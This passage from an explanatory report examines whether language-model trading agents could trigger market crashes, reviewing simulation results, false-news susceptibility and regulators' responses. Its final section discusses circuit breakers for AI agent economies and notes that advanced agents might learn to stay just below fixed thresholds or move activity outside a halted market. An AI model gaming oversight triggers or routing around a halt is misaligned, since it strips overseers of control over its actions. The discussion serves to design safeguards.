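The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market. The simulated stock was thinly traded, since selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered its price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but each agent would need to hold $30,000 of the same stock. If typical holdings were $3,000, a crash would take at least ten times as many agents.

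Timing matters even more. The next table shows how DeepSeek's results changed under different assumptions. Each setting had 30 or 50 runs, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier figures.

| Assumption | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Fall in 2010-style crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent decides every 4 minutes | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
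| Agents follow five investing styles | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Agents use three different models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |

When agents ran on separate cycles, the crash almost disappeared at 400 agents, but 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs. Separate cycles are probably more realistic, because customers set up their agents at different times and for different purposes. But schedules can synchronize agents again. Robinhood's example of its planned repeating feature is an agent that checks the market every morning, and thousands of customers might choose the same time.

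The test of the models' decisions may also exaggerate how easily false news fools an agent. Each model saw one headline and had to answer at once, so it could not search for confirmation. An agent with web access might look further, particularly if it used a model like Luna that sometimes asked for confirmation. The researchers did not test the models that Robinhood planned to offer.

The simulation may also overstate how well the controls work, because it assumes that buyers never leave the market. Many firms withdrew in May 2010, and if language-model agents became an important source of buying, freezing them all at once could have the same effect. The simulation is therefore good evidence that similar agents can cause a crash too slow to trigger LULD, but weak evidence about how many agents it would take or how safe a mass freeze would be.

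### Are the existing rules enough?

Officials disagree about whether these agents need new rules. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in May 2026 that AI does not require an entirely new regime, because firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they use (Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He acknowledged that errors could spread at "an alarming speed" if many firms adopted the same tools. But he said the SEC would not dictate which models firms used, since rules based on today's technology would become outdated.

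Seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives were more worried. In a letter to Atkins on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues asked 13 questions about agents on brokerage platforms. They asked whether the SEC had studied the risks of herding, in which many agents make the same trade, and of agents acting on false or manipulated information. They also asked whether the SEC required safeguards such as position limits, and whether Congress needed to give it more power.

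The Bank of England moved towards new rules in 2026. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said it was testing for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June it joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements in a project to observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

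On 30 June, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do. She suggested exploring controls similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a possible change of approach after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

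Wang and Saxena cite an earlier International Monetary Fund blog post that raised the issue, *Artificial intelligence can make markets more efficient—and more volatile* (October 2024).

Atkins's argument works best for one faulty agent. If the agent sends an enormous order, the broker's existing limits should block it, whether a person or a language model made the mistake. The argument is less convincing for herding. In the simulation, each agent placed a valid order for 300 shares, worth about $30,000, which few size limits would block. The danger came from 400 such orders in four minutes. A broker that hosted all the agents could see the total, but if four brokers hosted 100 agents each, each broker would see only a quarter of it.

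Responsibility is also unclear when customers bring their own agents. The lawmakers noted that brokers say in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise or monitor these agents. According to Roberts, Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows the agent's suggestions is like someone who has asked a friend. Under Atkins's principle, firms answer for the tools they deploy, but a broker could argue that the customer deployed the agent. Regulators could settle that question, and require brokers to enforce limits outside the model, without writing new AI rules.

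### Circuit breakers for economies of AI agents

Some researchers want to use circuit breakers beyond financial markets. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which AI agents buy services such as research or programming from one another. They argue that a large network of agents might together be able to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent could. Developers who tested each agent separately might miss this.

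One proposal would keep agents built on language models inside a controlled market, with monitored connections to the outside world. Circuit breakers, one of many safeguards, could trigger if transactions between agents suddenly multiplied, if one group took over most of the computing power, or if agents started creating new tools unusually fast. A mild response would raise the cost of transactions or slow down particular agents, while the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. The market would fully reopen only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

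Some evidence from financial markets supports starting with a narrow response. Some kill switches already target a single program, and the simulated freeze worked without halting other traders. But there is little evidence for milder market-wide measures. The NYSE's restrictions on index arbitrage had little clear effect on volatility, and South Korea had eleven market-wide halts in 2026 despite its sidecars.

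The condition for reopening looks harder to meet. Knight Capital's staff could not find the fault in their own router in time, and experts still disagreed about the 2010 crash after months of investigation. A network of agents could be harder to understand than either. If the network had to stay closed until someone explained the problem, a false alarm might keep it closed for days, and operators would be under pressure to choose a convenient explanation. Tokyo's opening pauses follow a simpler rule and can end without anyone knowing why the price moved.

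That rule needs a price, which an economy of agents may lack. There is no obvious equivalent of a reopening auction for thousands of agents halfway through writing software or booking deliveries. Stopping them could leave work in a worse state than before, much as a kill switch can leave an arbitrage program with only one side of its trade. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for a way to track every task that an agent has passed to others, so that overseers can stop them all, and for safe procedures to resume the work.

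They also want to keep the triggers secret and change them over time, because advanced agents might learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Market experience partly supports this. A known threshold can create a magnet effect, and a program that splits its orders can pass every limit on order size. But uncertainty about cancelled trades discouraged buyers in May 2010, and agents' owners might likewise avoid a market that could stop without warning. A compromise would be to publish what happens during a halt and how work resumes, while keeping the exact trigger secret.

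The controlled market would also need to cover every route agents can use. CME's futures pauses did not stop shares from falling elsewhere in 2010, or the pound in 2016. If agents could move their transactions to an outside service during a halt, the circuit breaker would stop only the activity its operators could see.
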